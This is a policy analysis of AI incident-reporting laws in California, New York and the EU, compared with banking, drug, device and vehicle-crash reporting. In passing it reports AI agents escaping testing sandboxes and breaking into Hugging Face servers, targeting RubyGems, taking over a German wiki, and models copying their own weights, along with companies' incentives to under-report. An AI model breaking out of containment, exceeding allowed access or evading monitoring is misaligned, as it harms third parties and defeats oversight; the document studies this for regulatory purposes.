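Needless reports do far more damage when a government uses reports to choose its targets, as in Takáts's model, than when investigators search an archive for a suspect they already have. Those investigators search by name, so reports about other people hardly get in their way. At the Internal Revenue Service, about one in ten of the criminal investigations opened in fiscal 2025 began with a suspicious activity report, but in about seven in ten of its cases, at least one such report was associated with the main subject.

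Even so, American authorities now treat the volume as a problem. In October 2025, FinCEN and four banking regulators published answers to questions about when banks must file reports. The answers cover suspected attempts to split up cash deposits, reviews of a customer after a first report, and decisions not to file (FinCEN, 2025). John Hurley, the Treasury under secretary responsible, said reports should help law enforcement instead of "overwhelming the system with noise". The version published by the credit union regulator, NCUA (2025), adds that how closely an institution monitors accounts should depend on its own risk.

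On 7 April 2026, FinCEN proposed a rule that also withdrew an earlier proposal from 2024, according to Orrick's *FinCEN and banking regulators propose overhaul of BSA/AML framework* (2026). Once a bank has properly set up a programme against money laundering, regulators could take certain actions only over the most serious failures in running it, and they would have to consult FinCEN first (FinCEN, 2026). FinCEN concedes in the proposal, as quoted in JD Supra's *FinCEN’s Proposed AML Regime Changes Focus on Results Not Paper*, that no institution can detect and report every potentially illicit transaction.

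This is close to Takáts's advice, because it reduces a bank's expected loss from not filing. It changes enforcement but leaves the vague idea of suspicion in place. It is not known whether it will reduce filings. The rule was still a proposal in late October 2026, when *Banks want AML data upgrade to complement US regulatory reform* (Haque, 2026) described a debate over whether it would make supervision smarter or merely weaker. Gentle signals have not reduced filings before. Takáts mentions that another bank regulator made it known in 2005 that it had no zero-tolerance policy, and banks now file several times as many reports as they did then.

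### How far the bank case carries over to AI

The authority would receive far fewer reports than FinCEN does. If each of the five largest developers lost control of its agents 80 times a year, roughly the number of cases that California's lawsuit alleges at OpenAI, and reported every case, the authority would receive 400 reports a year, about as many as FinCEN receives in 45 minutes.

A central assumption of Takáts's model is that the government cannot ask the bank how suspicious it really was, which no longer holds with so few reports. FinCEN could not ask this often, because about 335,000 institutions and other filers send it reports of various kinds, but a state office could easily ask about every AI incident. Banking is partly comparable because reporting is concentrated. FinCEN's *Year in Review for FY 2024* (2025) notes that ten filers produced about 45% of that year's suspicious activity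 reports, but those ten averaged more than 200,000 reports each.

The fines also differ greatly in size. FinCEN imposed more than $1.3 billion in civil penalties across three cases in fiscal 2025. The maximum fine for a first failure to report an AI incident in California or New York is $1 million.

Banks report on their customers, while AI developers usually report on themselves. Takáts justifies lower fines by arguing that banks are honest informants, not the criminals. A developer whose model has escaped is both the informant and the company at fault, so it has a strong reason to keep quiet that a bank does not. Cutting its fine would be more likely to reduce useful reports than needless ones.

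One part of New York's original definition did resemble the banks' position. "Unauthorized use of a frontier model" could include users bypassing a chatbot's safeguards. These events happen very often, the developer could blame somebody else for them, and software could detect them and draft the reports at almost no cost. Takáts warns that cheaper reporting makes crying wolf more likely. If lawyers had advised developers to report every attempt to get help with a weapon or a cyberattack, in case it counted as evidence of increased risk, New York might have received thousands of reports a month. Stolen weights and failed controls would have produced very few reports, and the legislature could have kept those categories while dropping unauthorized use.

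## The EU AI Act's longer list of harms

The EU AI Act covers more kinds of harm than the American state laws and sets no minimum number of victims. As of July 2025, only the EU and China had adopted incident reporting mandates for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025).

Article 3(49) of the act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly" leads to any one of four kinds of harm, which DLA Piper (2025) lists:

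1. a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
2. serious and irreversible disruption to the running of critical infrastructure
3. a breach of duties in EU law that protect fundamental rights
4. serious harm to property or the environment

An autonomous cyberattack that destroyed $900 million of property would almost certainly be a serious incident in the EU, though the damage would be too small to meet the catastrophe part of California's definition.

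The EU definition still leaves out near misses because all four of its categories require harm. Suppose an AI agent broke into a power company's control system and engineers disconnected the agent before the supply failed. The infrastructure category would not apply because the agent disrupted nothing. That category also covers only "irreversible" disruption, so on a literal reading, a blackout that ended after six hours might not count.

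### Separate duties for high-risk systems and general-purpose models

Article 73 applies to providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or scores people's credit. Article 55 applies to providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk. The act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's law. Both articles use the same definition of a serious incident.

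| | High-risk systems (Article 73) | General-purpose models with systemic risk (Article 55) |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient of the report | National authorities | The EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Deadline in the act | 15 days at most, 10 for a death, 2 for disrupted infrastructure | "Without undue delay" |
| Start date | Probably little effect before 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2025, with fines possible from 2 August 2026 |
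| Documents that explain the duty | Draft guidance and template, September 2025 | Guidelines and Code of Practice, July 2025, and template, November 2025 |

In *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025), the European Commission told providers to expect the duty to report serious incidents from August 2026. The EU has since postponed its main rules for high-risk systems. One of these rules requires some users of such systems to assess effects on fundamental rights, and Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, gives its start date as 2 December 2027. The reporting duty depends on the same category of systems, so it is unlikely to produce many reports before then.

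Predictions about reports on high-risk systems are therefore still untested, and all the practical experience so far comes from general-purpose models.

### Indirect harm and fundamental rights

The word "indirectly" covers cases where a person acts on an AI system's output. A hospital's software might wrongly rank a patient as low priority, and a doctor who relies on the ranking might send the patient home, where the patient dies. Few people would object to reporting that death. But if a hundred million people ask a chatbot about their health, some will follow bad advice and become seriously ill, and the developer will rarely know how much the advice contributed. *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act*, an academic article, raises the question of how to judge consistently when an incident that indirectly involves an AI system is serious. A cautious company may report every incident in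 which its product played any part.

The fundamental-rights category is even more open-ended, because it is the only one of the four without a minimum level of harm. The other three require a death or "serious" harm or disruption. Read literally, the definition covers even a single act of unlawful discrimination. Suppose employers use a recruitment tool to screen 200,000 applicants a year, and a flaw in it causes unlawful discrimination against one in 1,000. The provider could report 200 serious incidents, one for each person affected, or a single malfunction that affected 200 people. The definition does not specify which is correct.

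The penalties are also much larger than in the American laws, and the combination of vague wording and fines of this size is the most likely to produce defensive reporting. Latham & Watkins gives the maximum for failing to report as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Under California's $1 million penalty, a company with a 30% chance of discovery and a cost of $400,000 per report never had a financial reason to file. With the same chance of discovery, a cost of €400,000 per report and a €15 million fine, that company would report any event with at least a 9% chance of meeting the definition. If its turnover were €10 billion, the maximum fine would be €300 million and the cut-off would fall below 0.5%. No company would expect the maximum, but a tenth of it would still put the cut-off below 5%.

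The Commission's draft guidance on high-risk systems narrows some of the categories of harm. Taylor Wessing (2025) explains that the seriousness of property damage depends partly on how significant the property was and how permanent the damage is. Harm to the environment means irreversible or long-lasting damage to ecosystems. Providers may also send an incomplete first report and finish it later, which makes it easier to file early when they are unsure whether an event qualifies. However, Latham & Watkins describes the draft template as extensive, so a complete report could take a lot of work.

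The European Commission consulted on this guidance between 26 September and 7 November 2025, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025). Its *Targeted stakeholder consultation on the Commissions guidance on incident reporting* invited answers from companies that provide or use AI systems, industry organisations and academics, among others. In mid-October, DLA Piper reported broad industry criticism of the definition's undefined and vague terms, which companies said caused confusion when they tried to set up a reporting process. This confusion could lead to too many reports or too few, because two companies with the same doubt about a term could respond in opposite ways, depending on the consequences each would face for reporting.

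### How the guidelines and the Code treat cybersecurity breaches

None of the four parts of the definition mentions cybersecurity. The Commission's guidelines for providers of general-purpose models count cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but Fischer and Presta point out that these guidelines are not binding. The guidelines show how the Commission is likely to enforce the act, but a court could interpret it differently.

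The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is more specific. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* gives its deadlines as five days for cybersecurity breaches and 15 days for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The cybersecurity category includes theft of a model's weights and a model copying its own weights out of the developer's control. A company that follows the Code would therefore report stolen weights before anybody was hurt, which California's law does not require.

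The Code is voluntary. OpenAI and Anthropic signed it, while Meta refused in July 2025. A signatory can use the Code to show that it complies with the act, but the Code cannot widen the act's definition. If a signatory missed the five-day deadline, the Commission would probably still have to prove a violation of Article 55 before fining the company for failing to report.

Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, notes that the Code mentions near misses three times, though the act never does. Signatories have to consider near misses when they identify systemic risks. A near miss can also require a signatory to reassess its safety framework or update its report on a model. The signatory doesn't have to report the near miss as an incident, though the AI Office may learn something about it from the updated model report.

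### Whether the Hugging Face breach was reportable

OpenAI notified the AI Office that its models had broken into Hugging Face, which makes the breach the best available test of the EU definition. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* that the breach was reportable under the act but that future incidents may not be. Other commentators doubt that the breach was reportable, because of the harm it caused and the model that caused most of it.

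Fischer and Presta write that the definition arguably does not cover the attack, because it caused no death or injury, disrupted no critical infrastructure, infringed no fundamental rights and did no serious harm to property. They link this view to Bastians and Herbosch, who concluded the opposite about the breach.

Harm to property is the most likely of the four categories to cover this incident. The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). Hugging Face could repair much of the damage by rebuilding its servers and replacing its passwords, but it could not undo the copying of its code. It is unclear whether a court would call that serious harm to property. The incident is much easier to classify under the guidelines and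 the Code, because it was plainly a cybersecurity breach.

The other objection is that Article 55 may not have applied to the main model. The Next Web reads Article 55's duties as starting when a company places a model on the market, and OpenAI blamed the attack mainly on a research model it had never released. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, partly supports this reading. In Soares (2026), *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, he describes the act as "product legislation" and says experts have not agreed how far the AI Office can use its powers over a model that a company is still testing.

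The act also exempts research, testing and development before a model's release. This exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but the act uses that phrase for deliberate trials outside a laboratory, and OpenAI had meant to keep its test inside a sandbox.

The Commission takes a broader view. It told Soares that the duty to assess and reduce systemic risks, including loss of control, applies "across the entire lifecycle of the model", beginning with its main training run. This makes sense for a model the developer later sells, because the worst risks may appear before release. The duty is harder to apply to a model that never reaches the market, since the company may never have become its provider under the act.

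The AI Office has a way around this problem, because OpenAI's technical report names GPT-5.6 Sol as a second model involved in the attack. If GPT-5.6 Sol was on the EU market at the time, Article 55 could apply to its part in the breach, whatever the status of the research model. If the research model had carried out the same attack alone, OpenAI would have had a much stronger argument for not reporting it. This is a serious weakness in the law, because companies usually test their most capable models internally before anyone else can use them.

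On balance, a signatory to the Code that discovered such a breach should have reported it, as OpenAI did. Whether the act itself required the report is unsettled, and may remain so unless a company that failed to report one is taken to court.

### What the AI Office has asked since

In October 2026, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described the cases of OpenAI and Anthropic as a test of whether the act covers models that escape from testing. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays Euronews' finding that the AI Office judged the documents both companies volunteered insufficient and then sent them requests for information. *KI-Angriffe* (2026), a German news agency report, had already described the Commission's demand on 9 October.

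The AI Office has not published its reasons, but its questions give some idea of what information it lacked. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, said the requests covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of how people use the models. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. These topics are only a rough guide, because Virkkunen was describing a first round of requests sent to providers of the most advanced models around the world.

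Later questions were more closely tied to the incidents. Uuk's newsletter of 24 November summarises a report that the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for

- the number of incidents
- the places in the EU that they affected
- the changes each company had made to its risk assessment, security and safety practices
- information about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

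The question about the number of incidents suggests that, four months after the Hugging Face breach, the Commission did not believe it had a complete list. A duty to report only incidents that cause serious harm would not have produced one, because most of the known incidents did not clearly cause such harm.

The finding that the documents were insufficient concerned material that both companies had volunteered, so it does not show that OpenAI's notification was late or that the law required one. Fischer and Presta write that the AI Office "opened an investigation", but in early December a Commission spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies.

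Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reported on 6 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, citing a Bloomberg story based on people familiar with the matter. The investigations could open in December or January. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, despite the act's exemption for research. If the Commission pursues that theory, it could impose a large fine without deciding what a serious incident is, because the duty to assess risks is separate from the duty to report.

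### Why OpenAI notified the AI Office

OpenAI might have filed because it thought the law required a report (ordinary compliance), because it was unsure and feared a fine (defensive reporting), or because silence would have looked bad (reputation management). A company can have more than one of these motives, but each predicts different reporting in other cases. A company that is simply complying reports events above a consistent threshold. One that reports defensively also files doubtful cases, and one protecting its reputation files mostly about events outsiders already know about.

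OpenAI's other incidents are therefore useful evidence. In May 2026, its agents targeted RubyGems, an online software registry. Independent security researchers revealed this in September and alleged that the agents had tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI said that the agents had used the site for harmless tasks and to collect public information, and that it could not confirm the allegation. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, published on 18 September, quotes a Commission spokesperson as confirming that the company had not filed a formal incident report. Soares calls this a failure to submit a required report. That goes too far, because Euractiv itself says the law is not entirely clear about how serious an incident has to be before a company must report it.

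Sources disagree about whether OpenAI reported its agents' takeover of a German wiki to the European Commission. Asked about the wiki on 7 September, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier confirmed that the Commission had received an incident report from OpenAI. The Next Web and Hennis took this to be a report about the wiki, and ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web* (2026) also connected the two. But Euractiv states that OpenAI did not report the wiki incident. The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026) is consistent with either version, since Regnier could have meant the earlier report about Hugging Face.

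The answer matters because the wiki is the clearest candidate for defensive reporting. The agents produced about 18,000 posts over two months, but The Next Web found that they had stolen nothing and done no measurable harm. Hennis argues that the event probably fell below the legal threshold, and that OpenAI reported it partly because it had just promised better disclosure and a narrow reading of the law would have seemed inconsistent with that promise. The Code makes such a report less risky, since signatories agree that reporting is not an admission of wrongdoing. The Commission's reporting template gives the same assurance, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. If Euractiv is right, however, OpenAI did not make the report that Hennis tries to explain.

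Defensive reporting is the least likely explanation for the Hugging Face notification. A company that feared a fine of up to 3% of its turnover would have had good reason to report RubyGems too, at least once the researchers had published their allegations. By then, the Commission could already impose fines.

Concern for its reputation is a more plausible explanation, because the breach was already public and OpenAI would have looked much worse if European officials had learned of its role from the news. But publicity cannot be the whole explanation, because the RubyGems incident was also public and OpenAI still had not filed a report a week later.

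The known facts best fit the explanation that OpenAI was simply complying with the law, which it read fairly narrowly. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* says the company first understood the breach "primarily as a security issue", and the Code has a reporting deadline for security issues. OpenAI described the wiki takeover as misalignment, and neither the act nor the Code has a category for misalignment that does no harm. Euractiv also infers a relatively restrictive reading. OpenAI may have narrowed its reading strategically, particularly if it could have established what its agents did at RubyGems by investigating further.

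The form and its date would help settle the question. If OpenAI cited the Code's cybersecurity provision and sent the notification within five days of tracing the attack to its own models, that would suggest compliance. A notification sent only after its public statement on 21 July would point more towards concern for its reputation. Legal advice from that week would be better evidence, because it would show how likely OpenAI thought it was that the definition applied. Without those documents, outsiders could learn most from a formal report about an incident that no victim, journalist or independent researcher had already discovered.

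## Evidence from drug, device and vehicle-crash reporting

No AI incident law has been in force long enough to show how its wording affects reporting over several years. Drug companies, hospitals, device makers and carmakers have reported incidents for longer, and researchers have counted both the needless reports and the missing ones. In medicine, companies testing new drugs send the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) thousands of reports that contain very little useful information, while doctors fail to report most of the harm done by drugs already on sale.

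### Needless reports from drug trials

The company or institution running a trial of an experimental drug is called its sponsor. When something bad happens to a patient during the trial, the sponsor must send the FDA an expedited report if the event meets three conditions:

- It is serious, such as a death or a stay in hospital.
- It is unexpected, meaning that the document describing the drug's known risks to the trial's doctors does not list it.
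- There is a "reasonable possibility" that the drug caused it.

Mezher (2016), in *Drug Safety Reports Still Uninformative, FDA Officials Say*, gives the deadline as 15 days, or seven if the event is fatal.

The FDA tightened the third condition in a rule published in September 2010. A reasonable possibility now requires some evidence that the drug caused the event, and being unable to rule the drug out is not enough. One case of severe liver injury may be sufficient evidence, because drugs often cause it and it is otherwise rare. A single heart attack in an elderly patient usually isn't, so the sponsor has to compare how often heart attacks occur in patients who take the drug and in those who don't. CTTI's *Safety Reporting Meeting Summary* (2021) explains that sponsors should not send expedited reports on individual events when there is little reason to blame the drug. One stated goal of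 the rule was to eliminate "uninformative individual case reports", according to CTTI's *Safety Reporting Meeting Presentation Slides* (2021).

Jonathan Jarow and other FDA officials checked whether this had worked by comparing a random sample of 160 expedited reports from 2015 with the FDA's criteria. They published the results in 2016 as *The Majority of Expedited Investigational New Drug Safety Reports Are Uninformative*. Mezher recounts that only 38 of the reports met all three conditions, and that 16 of those described events the sponsor could have anticipated in such patients. That leaves 22 informative reports, or 14%. Given the sample size, the true share could be anywhere from about 9% to 20%.

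The rule didn't reduce the number of reports either. The FDA's cancer office received an average of 17,686 reports a year between 2006 and 2014, and Jarow's team found a slight increase after the rule took effect. If 14% is typical, about 2,500 of those yearly reports are informative.

Vague wording can explain only part of this over-reporting. In the sample, 54% of reports described events that the drug's own documents already listed as expected, which a fairly clear part of the definition excluded. Sponsors can check whether an event is expected largely by looking at a list, which is much easier than applying the "reasonable possibility" test.

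Jarow's team blamed liability risks, differences between countries' reporting rules, and unclear thresholds for reporting patterns across many patients. A better FDA definition would not remove the first two. A sponsor that has already prepared a report for a foreign regulator can send it to the FDA at almost no extra cost, and a lawyer may later ask why it didn't. Byatt, Mileham and colleagues write in *Assessing an ASCO Decision Aid for Improving the Accuracy and Attribution* that the doctors running trials also often wrongly classify events as serious or wrongly attribute them to the drug, and that these mistakes add to the reports sponsors send the FDA.

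The FDA had already tried to explain the rule in a final guidance document in 2012 and a later draft on how to assess safety data. After the audit, it planned to move the reports into a digital format that it could process and search, after a successful pilot (Oncology Practice Management's *FDA Perspective on Safety Reporting of Serious Adverse Events*). Byatt and colleagues, who included an FDA official, assessed a decision aid meant to help doctors classify events correctly. These measures could make needless reports easier to handle or prevent some honest mistakes, but they do little about a sponsor's fear of being sued.

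AI developers are unlikely to file as many reports as drug companies do. Cancer patients suffer many serious medical events whether or not they take an experimental drug, but frontier developers won't have to sort through a comparable number of injuries under California's law. The EU's rule on harm that AI "indirectly" causes is closer to the drug case, since many chatbot users will fall ill for reasons unrelated to the chatbot.

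The problem of overlapping rules applies much better to AI. A developer that must describe an incident to the EU AI Office has less reason to withhold the same description from California and New York, even if those states' definitions don't cover the incident. The audit also gives reason to doubt that a clearer definition alone would end defensive reporting.

### Missing reports from doctors and hospitals

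Once a drug is on sale, regulators depend heavily on doctors and other health workers to report harmful reactions. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed studies that had estimated how many reactions never reach the official system. To make each estimate, researchers searched intensively for reactions, for example in patients' records, and then checked how many had been reported.

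Across 37 studies, a median of 94% of drug reactions were missing from the official system. The median was still 85% in studies of particular serious reactions to particular drugs.

The 94% figure combines under-reporting with coverage gaps, because some reporting rules cover only certain reactions. It also doesn't show why doctors failed to report. *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals* (García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues, 2023) cites an earlier review that strongly linked under-reporting to health workers' knowledge and attitudes. Not knowing which reactions to report is partly a problem of definition, but attitudes such as indifference are not.

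*Impact of information letters on the reporting rate of adverse drug reactions* describes a randomised trial in Sweden. Researchers repeatedly sent one-page letters about drug reactions to some health-care units and not to others. The letters had no detectable effect on the overall reporting rate, but the units that received them sent more reports of reactions that Swedish regulations required them to report. This suggests that explaining the rules can improve people's choice of what to report, even if it doesn't make them more willing to report.

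American hospitals provide better evidence on how much non-reporting comes from definitions. The inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG) had already identified cases of harm in a national sample of patients on Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for older people, who left hospital in October 2008. Investigators then asked the hospitals for any internal incident reports about those cases. *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (HHS OIG, 2012) found that all 189 hospitals in the sample had incident reporting systems, but that these systems had captured 14% of the cases.

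Hospitals also explained why the other 86% of events went unreported. According to HealthExec's *OIG*, staff had not regarded 61% as reportable, while 25% were of a kind that staff usually reported but had missed this time. HealthExec presents these figures as shares of the unreported events, but they add up to 86%, so they must be shares of all events. On that reading, about seven in ten of the missing reports were missing because staff misunderstood what counted as reportable.

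The misunderstanding also affected serious cases. Staff reported only two of the 18 most serious events, which had caused death or permanent disability. Levy (2012), in *Tracking Adverse Events*, adds that 28 of the 40 reported events led to an investigation and five to a policy change, so the hospitals made some use of the reports they received.

The breakdown has a weakness because it relies on what hospitals told the inspector general. It is more comfortable for a hospital to say it did not think an event was reportable than to say it was too busy or afraid of blame, so some of the 61% and some of the 25% may really belong to those other causes. The study cannot measure workload and fear of blame separately.

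HHS OIG's companion study, *Few Adverse Events in Hospitals Were Reported to State Adverse Event Reporting*, avoids most of this difficulty because investigators compared each event with the requirements of state reporting laws. Its national estimates divide every 100 cases of harm as follows.

| What happened to the event | Out of 100 |
|---|---|
| It occurred in a state with no reporting system | 40 |
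| The state had a system, but its requirements did not cover the event | 48 |
| The state required a report, but the hospital did not file one | 11 |
| The hospital reported it to the state | 1 |

By this count, coverage gaps account for 88 of the 99 missing reports and breaches of the duty to report for 11. Hospitals' own systems had not identified most of those 11 events, so the inspector general blamed a failure to notice events more than a reluctance to report them. Definitions therefore explain far more of the missing reports than noncompliance does. Some states' definitions may still be sound, because the 100 cases include temporary harm that a state might reasonably exclude.

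Hospitals may have improved since then. HHS OIG's follow-up, *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, traced a newer set of cases and found that hospitals had missed half of them. The two results are not strictly comparable, because the follow-up also counted events as captured if other surveillance systems had caught them.

The hospital findings apply fairly well to AI developers. An engineer may treat an agent's escape from its sandbox as an ordinary bug, much as a nurse may treat an injury as a normal complication. In both cases, the lawyers who could recognise a reportable event never hear of it, even though neither employee is hiding anything. Developers have one advantage, because software can search their logs more easily than any hospital could reread its patients' records. Anthropic found its three break-ins by searching its logs.

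Fear of blame probably affects frontier AI developers differently than it affects nurses. A nurse reports to an employer, while a developer reports on itself to the state, so a decision to stay silent is more likely to come from the company than from one employee. Confidential reporting in aviation is designed to reduce individuals' fear of blame, and it may do less for a company worried about lawsuits.

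Nobody has yet produced a figure like 14% for AI. The inspector general could calculate that figure only because investigators had counted the harm independently of the hospitals' own reports. METR and Redwood Research came closest to such an independent count for AI when they examined OpenAI's transcripts, but they looked at one company over 18 days.

### Device malfunctions that have not yet hurt anyone

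American medical device makers have a risk-based reporting duty that works in practice. A manufacturer must report a death or serious injury that its device may have caused or contributed to. It must also report a malfunction that hurt nobody if a recurrence would be likely to cause or contribute to a death or serious injury. The ordinary deadline is 30 days after the manufacturer becomes aware of the event.

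Suppose a pump that delivers a heart drug stops during a routine check, with no patient attached. The manufacturer must report the failure if the same failure during treatment would probably seriously hurt a patient.

The device rule differs in two ways from the "increased risk of critical harm" in New York's original AI law. It requires that serious harm be likely if the malfunction recurs, whereas New York's wording covered any increase in risk. It also requires only one potential victim, not 100. The device rule is therefore easier to apply and covers much smaller dangers.

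It also brings in many reports. *Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers* (Everhart, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 4.4 million reports that manufacturers sent the FDA between September 2019 and December 2022. Becker's Hospital Review breaks them down in *1 in 3 FDA safety reports filed late*.

| Type of event | Reports | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
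| Death | 13,587 | 0.3% |
| Injury | 1.55 million | 35% |
| Malfunction | 2.87 million | 65% |

The FDA would have missed about two-thirds of manufacturers' reports if the law had required them only after someone was hurt. It received roughly 860,000 malfunction reports a year, more than 200 for each reported death. Americans use an enormous number of devices and many of them fail, so this volume doesn't prove over-reporting. Finding out how many of the reports are informative would require an audit like Jarow's, and the study of late reports did not attempt one.

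Manufacturers also sent 13.6% of the reports late. About two-thirds of those, or 9.1% of all the reports, arrived more than 180 days after the manufacturer learned of the event, according to HealthDay's *Considerable Proportion of Medical Device Adverse Events Reported Late* (2025). Nearly 30% were either late or impossible to check because their dates were missing or invalid, according to Schneider's *Nearly one-third of device adverse event reports were late or missing data* (2025).

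Three manufacturers and 13 devices accounted for 54.8% of the late reports (TechTarget's *Medical device report delays raise safety concerns*). Every manufacturer works under the same definition, so vague wording is unlikely to be the main cause of the delays. Poor systems or weak enforcement at a few companies would fit the pattern better. However, the study covered only events that manufacturers eventually reported, and some companies may have looked punctual because they never reported their doubtful cases. In an editorial accompanying the study, quoted in BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns* (2025), researchers argued that device safety also needs active surveillance using data from routine health care.

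The device rule shows that a legal duty can cover near misses on a large scale, but its wording only partly fits AI models. The rule would cover the hypothetical break-in at a power company that the EU AI Act leaves out, because somebody could easily die if the break-in happened again and nobody disconnected the agent in time.

The effects of repeating the Hugging Face breach are harder to predict. A pump does one job, so its maker knows roughly what a repeated failure would do to a patient, but a general-purpose model could repeat its behaviour almost anywhere. Another break-in at a model-sharing site would probably injure nobody, while the same behaviour inside a hospital's network might kill someone. Two honest developers could therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether a repeat would cause injury, depending on where they imagined it happening.

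"Malfunction" is also easier to define for a pump than for an AI agent, because a pump either meets its specifications or doesn't. OpenAI had told its agents to hack, so it would have had to decide whether an attack on the wrong target was a malfunction or a poorly designed test.

AI regulators should worry more about late reports being concentrated in a few companies than about the average delay. There are only about five large frontier developers, so one that reports late could account for most of the important incidents in a year.

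### Crashes of automated vehicles

The American system for reporting automated-vehicle crashes is the closest precedent for AI incident reporting, because the software that drives these cars is AI. In June 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) ordered named companies to report certain crashes. The order covers automated driving systems, which do all the driving in at least some conditions, and "Level 2" driver assistance, which steers and controls speed while a human driver keeps watch. A crash is reportable only if the system was engaged during the crash or in the 30 seconds before it.

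NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) defines a crash as a physical impact with another road user or property that results, or allegedly results, in any damage, injury or death. A vehicle also counts as involved if its driving contributed to somebody else's collision. The company's duty to report begins when it receives information about the crash in any form, including a news story, even if it has not verified the facts. NHTSA says it wanted a broad and objective definition so that companies would make fewer "subjective judgment calls" (*Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026)).

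Companies have a strong incentive to report. NHTSA estimates that one report takes two hours of staff time, or roughly $250 at its average labour cost of about $126 an hour. The penalty can reach $27,874 per violation per day. If the chance of discovery were 30% and a company counted only staff time, one day's maximum fine would make it worth reporting an event with a 3% chance of being one that had to be reported. It is seldom hard to tell whether a car has hit something, but with these incentives, vague wording would probably lead companies to report many doubtful cases.

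The order at first required too much reporting, because companies had to report every crash, however slight, of a vehicle with its automated driving system engaged. *Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type* (Wiacek, 2026) reviewed 1,493 of these crashes from July 2021 to June 2025. The automated vehicle was standing still in about 60% of crashes with the system engaged. In 97% of rear-end collisions, the other vehicle ran into the automated one. *Crash Scenarios Involving Supervised Automation* (Espeland, 2026) gives examples from the reports, including a car that reversed into a parked robotaxi with its hazard lights on.

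These reports complied fully with the order, but NHTSA could have learned little from many of them about how well the software drove. The revision that took effect on 16 June 2025 was meant to exclude some such reports. NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* sets out the changes.

| | Before the revision | After the revision |
|---|---|---|
| Minor crash, automated driving | Any crash | Damage expected to exceed $1,000, or the vehicle hit something or was the only one involved |
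| Death, hospital treatment, or a crash involving a pedestrian or cyclist | Report within one day, update within 10 | Report within five days |
| Driver-assistance crash where the only trigger is a tow-away | Reportable | Not reportable |
| Several companies know of one crash | Each reports | One is usually enough |
| No crashes that month | Report confirming this | No report |

NHTSA based the revision on thousands of reports. It had found that "fender bender" reports were less likely to lead to action, and that its staff often took several days to follow up on reports that companies had rushed to file within one day. It expects the time companies spend on reporting to fall from 31,319 hours a year to 19,208. Nearly half of that reduction comes from abolishing categories of paperwork, so the higher damage threshold explains only part of it.

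The number of crash reports does not appear to have fallen.

| Period | Automated-driving crashes | What the figure covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 148 | Light vehicles | Wiacek |
| 2023 | 295 | Light vehicles | Wiacek |
| 2024 | 495 | Light vehicles | Wiacek |
| 2024 | 537 | Incidents matching a study's criteria | *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* |
| January to June 2025 | 434 | Light vehicles | Wiacek |
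| 2025 | 1,021 | Incidents matching a study's criteria | *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* |

The totals in *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* cover more incidents than Wiacek's, about 8% more in 2024. If the same gap applied in 2025, there were about 470 incidents in the first half of the year, which was nearly all before the revision, and 550 in the second half. This estimate is rough because NHTSA also changed how it classifies the vehicles, but it shows no sign of a drop.

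Waymo accounts for much of the later total. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) counts 648 Waymo crashes in four metropolitan areas between June 2025 and April 2026, after removing duplicates. That is about 60 a month, compared with 72 a month for light vehicles across the industry in the first half of 2025.

The most likely reason is that automated cars were driving much more. The same study estimates that Waymo's cars covered about 116 million miles in those four areas during the period, a rate of 5.6 reported crashes per million miles. Without a matching figure for the months before the revision, nobody can tell how many crashes the higher threshold kept out of the reports. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) points out that a system covering more miles has more chances to produce a reportable event,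 so counts alone cannot show which system is safer. NHTSA does not require companies to report their mileage.

Driver-assistance reports seem to have risen even faster. *Data-Driven Analysis of Crash Patterns in SAE Level 2 and Level 4* (2025) uses 2,703 entries from NHTSA's files for both kinds of system from 2021 to July 2024, or fewer than 1,000 a year. NHTSA now expects 3,704 initial reports a year on driver assistance alone, and says the number received since the revision is consistent with that. Many more cars now have the technology. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers, says roughly half of new vehicles for the 2025 model year have one form of it.

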